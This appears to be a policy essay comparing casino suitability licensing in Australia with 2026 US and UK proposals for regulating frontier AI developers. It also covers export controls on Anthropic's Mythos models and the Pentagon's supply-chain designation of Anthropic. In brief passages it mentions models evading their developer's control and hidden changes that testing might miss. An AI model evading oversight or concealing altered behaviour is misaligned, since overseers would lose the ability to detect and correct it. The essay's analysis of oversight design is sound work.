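A casino can stay open under a different operator. Blackstone's purchase of Crown and MGM's trust both changed who owned a casino while it stayed open. But a state that cancels a licence needs somebody else to run the business immediately. Finkelstein recommended that a replacement manager be able to run the casino as the old operator's agent and sell its property. Lenders and other outsiders would need the regulator's permission to seize equipment that the manager was using. These provisions may matter more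 than the size of the maximum fine, because they reduce the harm that cancellation would do and so make it easier to threaten.

The states were also inconsistent about which shareholders lost money. Blackstone offered A$8.9 billion for Crown, according to Business News Australia. At that price, the 37 per cent that Packer's company held in late 2021 was worth about A$3.3 billion. A sale on those terms is close to what the English judges in the Knightsbridge case had warned against. Star had behaved in much the same way as Crown, but its shareholders lost nearly everything, mostly because it ran short of money before it found a buyer.

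### Why Crown recovered and Star has not

Crown and Star differ in several ways that might explain why Crown is suitable again and Star is not. Crown got a new owner in 2022, before any regulator had cleared Crown. Star got one in 2025, when it was close to insolvency and Bally's led its rescue, taking a 38 per cent stake.

A new owner does not always have the attitude a regulator wants. Soo Kim, who chairs Bally's, also became Star's chair in early 2026. At that October's shareholder meeting, he said he was "mystified, horrified" by how Star had been treating its high rollers, many of whom could not get through its identity and background checks. He called this the company's biggest problem, according to The Queenslander's *‘The fire is out’ but problems remain at casino group* (2026). Kim blamed Star rather than the regulators, because Crown's Sydney casino accepts these customers under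 the same rules. He may well be right that Star was applying the rules badly, and clumsy checks do not stop criminals, but Star lost its good name by being too accommodating to high rollers, and its chair's first priority is now to win them back.

Money may explain part of the difference. Crown could pay its penalties with help from its owner's group, while Star was losing more than A$20 million a month in early 2026. Average daily revenue at Star's Sydney casino has fallen 20 per cent since October 2024, when the state required gamblers to use identity cards and limited cash to A$5,000. Kim now says that the Sydney and Gold Coast casinos bring in more cash than they spend. Better finances have not been enough to end the suspension, which the commission extended in September 2026 because of doubts about governance, leadership and culture, as Evans reported.

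Crown Melbourne also faced a firm deadline, while the end date for Star's manager keeps moving. The September 2025 extension followed a submission from Star and its manager, Nicholas Weeks, according to Capital Brief's *The Star Sydney’s casino licence suspension extended to March 2026*. In April 2026 the government amended a regulation to keep Weeks in place for another six months, the NSW Independent Casino Commission announced, and his term has since been extended by nine more. Each extension was probably sensible at the time, but together they have let Star run a casino for more than four years after two inquiries found it unsuitable.

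Star's staff falsified records while the manager was there, and its chairman and chief executive privately discussed suing him. Victoria's Special Manager reported nothing like this at Crown. He did not catch the hundreds of self-exclusion breaches at the Melbourne casino during his term, but there is no sign that Crown hid them from him.

With only two companies to compare, nobody can tell which of these differences mattered most. The differences also affect each other. A company with a rich owner can more easily be open about its failings, and a deadline gives it a reason to be. Star was short of cash, and its leaders resented a manager whose term had no firm end, which may be partly why they were less open with him.

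### Was it regulatory capture?

The economist George Stigler gave the theory of capture its best-known form in 1971. He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation, which then works mainly for its benefit. Firms want things only a state can provide, especially protection from new competitors, and can offer politicians votes and money in return. The public pays for this, but each person loses too little to organise against it.

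Casino licensing partly fits Stigler's theory. An exclusive licence protects a casino from competitors, and in 2014 Crown also bought promises of compensation if the state tightened certain rules. But the theory does not easily explain why, after 2019, the same governments ordered public inquiries into their casinos and Victoria raised its maximum fine a hundredfold. Perhaps these arrangements last only while they attract little public attention.

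The general evidence for capture has also been weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. As early as 1974, the legal scholar Richard Posner complained that research on capture had "not been systematic" (quoted in Moss and Carpenter, *Conclusion*). *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (Carpenter and Moss 2014) says that generations of studies had mostly found correlations, and proposes a stricter standard. Under this standard, anyone who alleges capture should explain what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and show that the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused it. The book containing the chapter, *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argues that people often misdiagnose capture and that governments may be able to prevent it.

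Carpenter and Moss judge capture by where policy ended up and who pushed it there. Casinos suit this standard because the law defines the public interest fairly clearly, starting with keeping criminals out. Melbourne may count as a partial case of capture, even though its officials never took Crown's side. Finkelstein wrote that Crown "bullied the regulator", so Crown's intent is plain, and some decisions went its way. The regulator left the China arrests out of its 2018 review and accepted that Crown had met a recommendation when it had not.

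The Perth case looks worse but is less clear-cut by the same standard. Nobody has shown that Crown arranged its employees' friendship with the chief casino officer to influence him. The repeal of the junket rules at Crown's request is better evidence, although Western Australia might have followed Victoria's example anyway. A looser standard would presume capture whenever an agency regularly adopts what the industry proposes. That would easily include Perth, but it would also include an agency whose industry happened to make good proposals.

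Most Australian writing on the subject does not go into this. *InDaily* described a culture of regulation "bent to the influence of gambling operators". In 2019 Monash Lens' *The Crown allegations show the repeated failures of our gambling regulators* complained of failures across the sector. After Bergin reported, Monash Lens' *'Not suitable'* saw little sign that Victoria's regulator had "the wherewithal to take on Crown", which describes weakness rather than capture. The Victorian Auditor-General's audits are better evidence than these comment pieces because the auditors examined the regulator before the scandal broke. They mostly found too few staff and too little training. Capture is hard to measure anywhere, and an essay published by ProMarket notes that there are no accepted metrics for identifying it and too few qualified people to apply them without bias.

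The cases give uneven support to the four usual explanations:

- Lack of information has the strongest support. In every case except MGM's, the company knew important things that its regulator did not, and much of this came out only once journalists or investigators got hold of documents and witnesses.
- Lack of staff and expertise made this worse. Perth's regulator had no chief executive and had never chosen the chief casino officer on whom it depended, as Meadows (2021), in *Witness Statement*, told the royal commission. But Massachusetts had detectives working on Wynn Resorts and still missed the founder's settlement, so more staff would not have been enough.
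- Social ties matter only in Perth, on the available evidence. Other regulators failed in similar ways without them.
- Revenue and jobs explain why governments did not cancel licences better than they explain why regulators missed the misconduct. The split between Nevada and New Jersey over MGM's partner fits the same explanation, but it is a single comparison.

We cannot fully separate these causes using the cases. A regulator with few staff asks fewer questions and so learns less. The government that sets its budget also collects the casino tax, so dependence on that revenue may be why the regulator is short of staff. No document in these inquiries shows a minister cutting the regulator's budget to please a casino, but dependence on the revenue could keep the budget small without anyone intending it.

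### The casinos nobody investigated

All these cases became known because something had gone wrong or a regulator strongly suspected that it had. They can show how a suitability test fails, but they are poor evidence of how often it does. Estimating the failure rate would require knowing how many unfit companies the test had kept out or improved, which the inquiries had no reason to count.

Much of the benefit of a licensing test would be hard to see, because a company with criminal partners may never apply, and another may drop an investor or an executive before the regulator asks. A few examples of this benefit are on record, such as the executives Bally's had to remove in New Jersey and the Caesars bid in Massachusetts, but public inquiries are not held into casinos that unsuitable companies were kept from running.

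More Australian cases make the pattern in Australia look broader, but they do not show what the suitability test achieved elsewhere. *SkyCity Agrees A$21m Adelaide Settlement with Reforms* (Mitic, 2026) reports one such case. In June 2026 SkyCity, which runs the Adelaide casino, settled a review for A$21 million and accepted cash limits, independent control of its board and governance reforms lasting into 2028. AUSTRAC had already taken the company to court.

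Casinos that have never had a scandal may be honest, or they may never have faced a determined reporter or a class action. When the Royal Commission into the Casino Operator and Licence compared foreign regulators in 2021, a state police unit had a permanent presence at all 12 Atlantic City casinos. New Jersey also vets senior employees individually. If any regulator makes the suitability test work without a public scandal, it is probably New Jersey's. But nobody has put its casinos through hearings like Bergin's or Finkelstein's, and Crown Melbourne also looked suitable in 2018, before Finkelstein's hearings.

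## What has been proposed for licensing AI developers

None of the detailed American proposals of 2026 would require AI companies to prove they are fit to build frontier models, the way casino companies must prove they are fit to run casinos. The proposals mostly regulate models, published safety plans and company reports. The closest any of them comes to a fitness test is a licence for the auditors who would inspect developers.

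### Earlier plans for a licence

Licensing had more support a few years ago. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities and be able to take the licence away. That September two of the subcommittee's senators, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework for a licensing law. An independent body would license companies that built sophisticated general-purpose models. A company would have to register information about its models and run programmes for managing risk, testing models before release and reporting incidents. These conditions concerned a company's procedures and did not include honesty, although the body could have audited applicants and might have caught some of them lying. The framework never became law.

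ControlAI, a campaign group, proposed a stricter system in *A Narrow Path* (2024), with separate licences for training powerful models, running very large data centres and putting a trained model to new uses. This would have let a regulator stop a dangerous project before it began, or catch a problem later that it had first missed. But each licence was for an activity, and depended mainly on how dangerous that activity was.

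### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, put forward in the US House of Representatives in July. It grew out of a discussion draft, summarised in DLA Piper's *US Federal*, that Obernolte released in June with Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The bill covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties depend on the developer's size. A "large" developer has earned more than US$50 million and spent at least US$1 billion on AI development over the past three years. The figures for a "very large" developer are US$5 billion and US$10 billion.

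Under the bill, a large developer would have to pay a fee and file a yearly statement with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security before it could develop, release or operate a frontier model. A privately held company would have to name everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it, or has done so in the past five years. This resembles the first pages of a casino licence application, but casino regulators collect owners' names so that they can investigate the owners, whereas the bill gives the Under Secretary no power to reject a statement because of the people named in it. The penalty for filing false information, or not filing, would be US$10,000 a day.

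The rule is also much looser for companies listed on the stock market, which would have to name only owners of 50 per cent or more. Crown was listed, so it would not have had to name James Packer's company, which held about 46 per cent of its shares in early 2019.

The bill's licences would go to auditors, called independent verification organisations. A very large developer would have to hire one and give it access to staff, systems and unredacted records. The auditor would judge whether the company's safeguards were adequate, including for models it used only internally. At least every six months, it would report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, much as Bergin wanted casino auditors to do.

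To get a licence, an auditor would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, describe its staff's qualifications and submit an adequate plan for its work. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if the plan proved misleading, if the auditor lost its independence, or if models it had verified were inadequately safeguarded because of the auditor's failings. The auditor would therefore be judged on its competence, honesty and record, as a casino operator is, but the AI developer would not.

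To pass, a developer must achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The auditor would also examine the company's governance and might find signs of dishonesty. But a developer that had misled officials for years could still pass if its current safeguards were good enough.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than US$1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, with renewals. At a hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. Unresolved doubts would therefore count in the company's favour, whereas in casino law they count against it.

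### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed

OpenAI's plan, published on 2 June 2026, is much weaker than the licence Altman described three years earlier. Under the plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, would evaluate the most capable ones before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not approve or block a release. The developer would publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reprints the plan with a critique of each provision.

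Khan, a researcher at the Institute for Security and Technology, thinks this makes a "mandatory" evaluation closer to advisory, and that the rule would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. She suggests extending a missed deadline for a limited time. Victoria took the opposite approach to OpenAI's with Crown, whose Melbourne licence would have ended if the regulator had run out of time. OpenAI reasonably argues that a company should not have to wait because the government has hired too few people. But under its plan the public would bear the risk of that understaffing, and a company that disliked evaluations would benefit from keeping CAISI underfunded.

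Eight days after OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) published a framework that offers legislators several options for blocking unsafe models. An agency could step in for any of these reasons:

- the developer had not completed and published the required reports and evaluations
- the outside evaluator was not independent or qualified enough
- the evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly
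- the developer's own assessment or the evaluator's had found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing new models until the developer had corrected the violation and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. The ban comes close to suspending a developer's licence, because a company could lose permission to release a safe new model over how it handled an old one. The company would also have to certify each year that it had followed its own safety framework, and would face penalties for misrepresenting its compliance.

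One of Anthropic's suggested safeguards would rule out a general fitness test. It would bar officials from giving a developer an advantage or disadvantage on grounds "unrelated to the model's evaluation record" or to the model's dangerous capabilities. This is meant to stop officials from rewarding friends and punishing critics, which is a serious concern with any test of character. But it would probably also prevent an agency from considering that a company had deceived a different regulator, or that its executives had done so at a previous firm, both of which casino regulators treat as warning signs.

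In an essay published with the framework, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that the government's early actions on AI were "at least a year out of step" with progress. The bill Anthropic later took to lawmakers seems more cautious than its framework. Politico reported on the draft in October, and Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) gives the details. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to suspend a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk on the FRONTIER Act's scale and the harm would come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. As reported, failure to publish a required evaluation would not be enough. The judge would decide before any suspension, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary suspend a model first and defend the decision afterwards.

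Outside evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Under the draft as reported, an evaluator who found something alarming in the first week of a two-month review would not have to tell anyone until the review was over.

The size of the fines matters more for AI developers than for casinos because the developers are so much larger. The FRONTIER Act allows fines of up to US$1 million a day for each violation of most of its rules, including the ban on knowingly false statements in public reports about models, and up to US$10 million a day for defying an emergency order. According to Tech Times UK, Anthropic's revenue is running at about US$65 billion a year, or US$178 million a day. A US$1 million fine would equal about eight minutes of that revenue, a smaller share than the old maximum fine was for Crown. A company could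 face several fines at once, and anyone who wilfully broke an emergency order could go to prison for up to ten years. But Anthropic's June proposal, under which fines would rise with global revenue and repeated violations, would better deter ordinary dishonesty.

### Who examines the company, and who pays

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would give the government a larger role. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that the government set minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks and use its own examiners to check that each framework is adequate and that the company follows it. Some examiners would form a permanent oversight team modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest American banks. ARI gives a good reason for having both tests and examiners. Tests can reveal that a model has crossed a danger threshold without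 the developer responding, while examiners can discover that the developer never ran the tests.

Of these proposals, ARI's would let a regulator learn the most about a company's character. The examiners would see the company from the inside, as Victoria's Special Manager did. They could not direct the company's board as he could, and ARI does not propose that they rule on whether the company is fit to continue. The proposal would penalise knowingly false statements but never truthful disclosures, which gives a company some reason to report its own failures. It would also rotate examiners and restrict their moves to industry jobs, which might prevent the kind of friendships that caused trouble in Perth.

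Under ARI's proposed rules, senior officials could immediately halt a model that posed a danger the standards did not yet cover, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. ARI presents the rules partly as a replacement for the Trump administration's existing practice of holding back releases based on unspecified criteria.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-funded standards body. Industry funding need not make an overseer weak. Crown paid for the Special Manager and the regulator's costs, and neither seems to have been more lenient as a result. It matters more whether the company can choose its examiner and limit the work, as Crown did when Victoria told it to review its junket controls. The FRONTIER Act lets developers choose among licensed auditors. Anthropic recognises the risk of "evaluator shopping" and suggests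 that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. ARI would pass audit fees through a fund run by the regulator and limit how much of an auditor's income could come from one developer.

Khan questions whether private auditors are needed. Governments usually rely on them when there are too many inspections for officials to handle, but there are only about five frontier developers, and hardly anyone outside them is yet qualified to do the work. Officials could probably start sooner and would not depend on the companies for their income. But the government would have to hire from the same few companies and would struggle to match their pay.

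### Britain's missing powers

Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but only because the developers cooperate. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's rules. The government has no legal power to demand access to a model, require evidence of safety before release, or restrict or halt a model's deployment. Nobody has to report incidents, and the committee thinks that staff who speak out need more protection. It wants developers to have a legal duty to prevent harm, as well as specific rules to fill the gaps.

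The ten gaps concern harms, models, information or remedies, not whether a developer is trustworthy. The committee notes that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee action when a company and the institute disagree about a model's safety. A licence with conduct conditions would be one way to address this. But American and Chinese firms build most of the advanced models, so Britain could probably do little more than keep an unsuitable developer out of its own market, as New Jersey did with MGM.

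Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, questioned the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, about the subject on 30 November. In *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Byrne (2026) reports that Burnham called the day the start of "a new conversation about AI" and announced principles for AI safety. Byrne thought the principles took up much of what the committee had recommended.

### Laws already passed, and a proposed ban

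California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are state laws that require the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The California and New York laws also prohibit certain false statements, and California protects employees who report dangers. Crown's former China staff were reluctant to talk to investigators, which suggests that this protection could matter a great deal.

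Under all three laws, a developer that lies to a state can face penalties, but it cannot lose a licence because the laws do not license developers. ARI also objects that the laws do not ensure that a framework is good, so a developer can comply by publishing weak promises and keeping them.

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own rules on developers about transparency, audits and incident reports. OpenAI also wants federal law to replace state laws on frontier safety. Khan warns that if Congress overrides state laws before the federal tests and auditors exist, there may be years in which neither system works. DLA Piper notes that the June draft protected whistleblowers. The FRONTIER Act has no section on them, though it would let members of the public report incidents confidentially. It would probably leave California's protection for employees in place.

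In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a very different bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Congress has not passed. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain precursor traits, pause advanced development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. A ban applies however honest the developer is. Licensing companies by their fitness makes sense only if the government has already decided that the activity is acceptable when suitable companies do it. Victoria had to decide whether casinos were acceptable before it could consider who should run one.

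### Does the developer's record count?

The table compares the four most detailed proposals of 2026 and Anthropic's draft bill as Politico reported it.

| Proposal | What it controls | Who can stop a model | Ground for stopping it | Penalties | Does the company's honesty or record count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Models and safety practices; it licenses auditors | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Up to US$1 million a day, or US$10 million for defying an emergency order | Fines for false statements; a fitness test for auditors only |
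| OpenAI's blueprint | Models, before release | Nobody | None | "Enforceable consequences", with no amounts | Only through audits and disclosure |
| Anthropic's framework | Models and reporting | An agency, possibly through a court | Missing or poor evaluations, or significant catastrophic risk | Fines scaled to revenue; a ban on further models | Yes, for breaches of its reporting duties |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Models | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent catastrophic risk from three causes | Suspension of the model | Apparently not as a ground for suspension |
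| ARI's blueprint | Models and safety practices | Senior officials for 72 hours, then a court | Present or imminent severe harm | Penalties set by statute, with no amounts | Penalties for knowingly false statements |

Every proposal in the table treats dishonesty as an offence at most, while casino law also treats it as evidence of how the company will behave in future. Crown Melbourne had to repay the tax it had avoided, and the scheme also counted against its suitability. Under most of the proposals, an AI developer caught in a comparable lie would pay the fine and submit its next model on the same terms as everyone else. Only Anthropic's June framework might make it wait, and only until it had corrected that violation.

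The gap could be deliberate. A model's test results are easier to defend in court than an opinion about a company's character, and a narrow rule gives officials less room for abuse. The gap makes less sense if developers produce much of the evidence about their own models, as they would to some degree under all these plans. An evaluator must then judge how far to believe the company, and the company's record is some of the best evidence for that.

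### Would a licence protect the companies that already have one?

The most common objection to licensing is that it would help today's leading developers and hurt their future rivals. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, are among those who have argued this. They do not oppose all regulation of companies. In 2025 they proposed rules that would apply to a company based on its spending on AI research, rather than to each model it trained. The worry is about requiring permission, because applications cost money, permits can take a long time, and established firms have the lawyers and contacts to deal with officials.

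Cost is the weakest of these arguments at the thresholds now under discussion. Khan fears that audits and evaluations could act as a "tollbooth" for a start-up that reaches the frontier, but says this depends on where the threshold sits and who pays. The FRONTIER Act requires a licensed auditor only once a company has spent US$10 billion in three years, and even an expensive background investigation would add very little to that. The casino comparison is also misleading in one respect, because Crown's licence was exclusive, while a government could license every AI developer that passed the test.

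The thresholds may not stay so high, because better training methods will let companies build dangerous models with less computing power. A rule meant to cover those models would eventually apply to much smaller firms. ARI and Anthropic both suggest moving in time to thresholds based on what a model can do. The FRONTIER Act avoids burdening small firms by letting officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, so it would miss a small firm with a dangerous model. No threshold avoids both problems, and a cheaper, simpler licence for smaller developers would reduce the burden on them without removing it.

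Delay is a stronger argument against approving each model than against licensing developers. If officials must approve every model, each release waits for them. A licensed developer could release models between reviews, so a slow regulator would mostly hold up newcomers applying for their first licence. Existing developers would probably receive provisional licences, because no government would shut them all down while it investigated them, but a newcomer that waited a year could fall too far behind to catch up. A regulator could reduce this unfairness by giving newcomers provisional licences too, with examiners on site while it completed its checks.

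Influence over the rules is harder to deal with. Khan points out that developers would help design the tests and supply many of the measurements, and argues that a neutral law resting on industry-written benchmarks is "in effect, an industry regime". George Stigler saw the same danger in regulation generally. It applies to model testing at least as much as to licensing, so rejecting licences would not remove it. Developers might find a fitness test harder to shape, because it depends less on technical benchmarks and more on whether a company told the truth, which outsiders can judge.

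The proposals offer a little evidence about who expects to gain from licensing. The leading developers would have good reason to ask for a licence if they thought it would mainly protect them. Altman asked for one in 2023, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic asked for a developer licence in June 2026. They may have decided they no longer needed protection, or recognised that a government could revoke a licence.

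The casino cases strengthen the objection in one way. An incumbent should risk losing its licence in exchange for any protection the licence gives it, but the Australian governments never took a licence from Crown or Star. If AI regulators were equally reluctant, the leading developers would get the protection without much of the risk. Licences that expired unless the regulator renewed them, as Crown Melbourne's would have in 2024, would reduce that danger, provided the government had also decided what would happen to the company's models and customers if the licence expired.

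## Licensing without a law: the US government and AI developers in 2026

While Congress considered these proposals, the Trump administration was already deciding when companies could release some AI models. It also declared one developer, Anthropic, a security risk and ordered the military to stop using its products. No federal statute requires AI developers to be licensed, so officials relied on laws about exports and government purchasing.

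### An order that ruled out licensing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. President Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He told officials to devise a classified test of models' hacking abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. A May draft that was not adopted allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

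The order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models. It also gives nobody a right enforceable against the government in court. Executive orders usually contain a clause like this, but here it means a developer unhappy with how officials ran the scheme would have little to sue over.

### Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

Ten days later the Commerce Department did require a licence, under export law. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a notice that a particular company needs a licence for certain exports. The letter covered any transfer of the Mythos and Fable models to a foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic disabled its newest versions, Mythos 5 and Fable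 5, the same day. Americans lost access too, presumably because the company could not reliably tell which users were foreign.

The government did not publish the letter, but Reuters obtained a copy (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*). Lutnick's stated concern was that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models (Kim 2026, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*). That is a reasonable fear about a model that is good at hacking. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* is very critical of the administration but accepts that the restriction may have been legitimate.

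The legal basis for the controls was less secure. Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a related export regulation (Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls*). But foreign customers of an online model receive its answers, not the model itself. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog considers whether individual answers could count as controlled technology if they helped someone develop a controlled item. It objects that Lutnick's letter applied to the models themselves and did not mention answers. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global (2026)).

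About two weeks after the letter, the department let Anthropic give access to a list of named organisations and to its own foreign staff, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. On 30 June it withdrew the licence requirement altogether after 18 days (Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)). Courts had little time to test the legal theory, so a later administration could try it again.

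OpenAI received a request instead of an order. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, and said that officials had asked for the limited release. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a general release.

Officials treated OpenAI similarly even though it had signed its own contract with the military, which suggests that they were worried about what the models could do and were not simply pursuing a grudge against Anthropic. But nobody outside the government can check this, because officials published no standard that either model had failed. In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework that Trump had ordered, but it did not publish that either. Both the Center for American Progress and ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* call the result "de facto"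 licensing. The Center also points out that officials could use their influence over early access to give one political party's committee a new model before an election and refuse it to the other.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The administration's dispute with Anthropic over military contracts was about the company as well as its product. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024 under terms that banned using them for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two, saying that Claude was not reliable enough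 for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance.

On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply chain risk" and that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

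The government's main argument is that a military cannot depend on a supplier that might interfere with its own product. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, made the case in a four-page memo:

- AI models are opaque and easy to manipulate, so Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation it disapproved of.
- Its terms would constrain the military more than the law does, and it wanted an "approval role" in operations. Michael later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception.
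- Someone at the company had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation that the existing contract allowed.
- Anthropic had turned private negotiations into a public dispute, which made it harder to trust.

Thayer (2026) defends the designation on similar grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a supplier the military relies on creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses.

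This is essentially the argument for a fitness test. When officials cannot fully inspect a product, they have to consider whether they can trust its maker. The Pentagon had already done this when it gave Anthropic a top-secret security clearance after 18 months of vetting, while the same two restrictions were in force. An earlier approval can be wrong, as Victoria's 2018 review of Crown was, but officials should be able to say what they have learned since.

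### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The company had given undisputed evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model first. The government stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation. It argued instead that a future model might contain hidden changes, but offered no evidence that its tests would miss them. It also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other developer's "black box" model.

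The remaining issue was trust, and Lin found that the government's distrust came mainly from Anthropic's public criticism. She ruled that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation. She also noted that Hegseth had threatened to use a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, and that Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the designation that they were "very close" to a deal.

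The government's worry about hidden changes is still serious, because tests only sample how a model behaves. But it applies to every developer, so it cannot explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic unless there was a particular reason to distrust the company.

Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), upholding a parallel designation under a 2018 purchasing law by two votes to one. The rulings differed partly because the statutes do. The one before Lin concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or "subvert" a system, while the 2018 law also covers anyone who might "manipulate" it. The majority read "manipulate" to include skilfully controlling something, even without a bad motive, so the test was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it" (CCIA's *D.C.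 Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026)). The majority also thought judges should defer more to the military on national security. On free speech, it held that the designation resulted from Anthropic's refusal of contract terms and not from what the company had said, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

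Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop "nefarious actors" who work by deception. On the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, shares her concern.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). After Lin's ruling, Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge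 blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). For now, Anthropic has beaten one designation and is still subject to the other.

### How the procedure compares with a casino inquiry

| | Casino inquiries | Export order on Mythos and Fable | Supply-chain designations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Listed in casino law | Broad export powers, with no published threshold for models | Statutory definitions of "supply chain risk" |
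| Evidence | Sworn witnesses and compulsory documents | Not published | A four-page memo |
| Right of reply | Before the findings | None known before the order took effect | An appeal to the Pentagon within 30 days, after the decision took effect |
| Reasons | Long public reports | An unpublished letter | Social media posts, then documents that came out in court |
| Who judged the company | A commissioner, then the regulator or minister | The Commerce Secretary | The Secretary of War, who was also the customer |
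| Court review | Available in some places, such as New Jersey | Perhaps possible, but the order ended after 18 days | Two courts, with opposite results after about six months |

The lack of a right of reply affected accuracy as well as fairness. Lin thought the Pentagon had misunderstood how Claude works and that Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake if it had seen the memo. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it did not receive the written determination under the 2018 law until 19 March. When the company asked the Pentagon to reconsider, the Pentagon reviewed its own decision and upheld it in June (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*).

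A right to reply can cause long delays. Crown used its right to help drag out Victoria's China investigation for more than three years, and officials could point out that an emergency could not wait that long. But the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, which was ample time to send Anthropic the memo and read its answer.

Hegseth's double role is harder to defend than the speed. He wanted the contract, took offence at the refusal and then decided whether the company was a danger. By contrast, Bergin and Finkelstein were not negotiating with Crown for anything when they assessed its suitability.

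### How a fitness test becomes a political weapon

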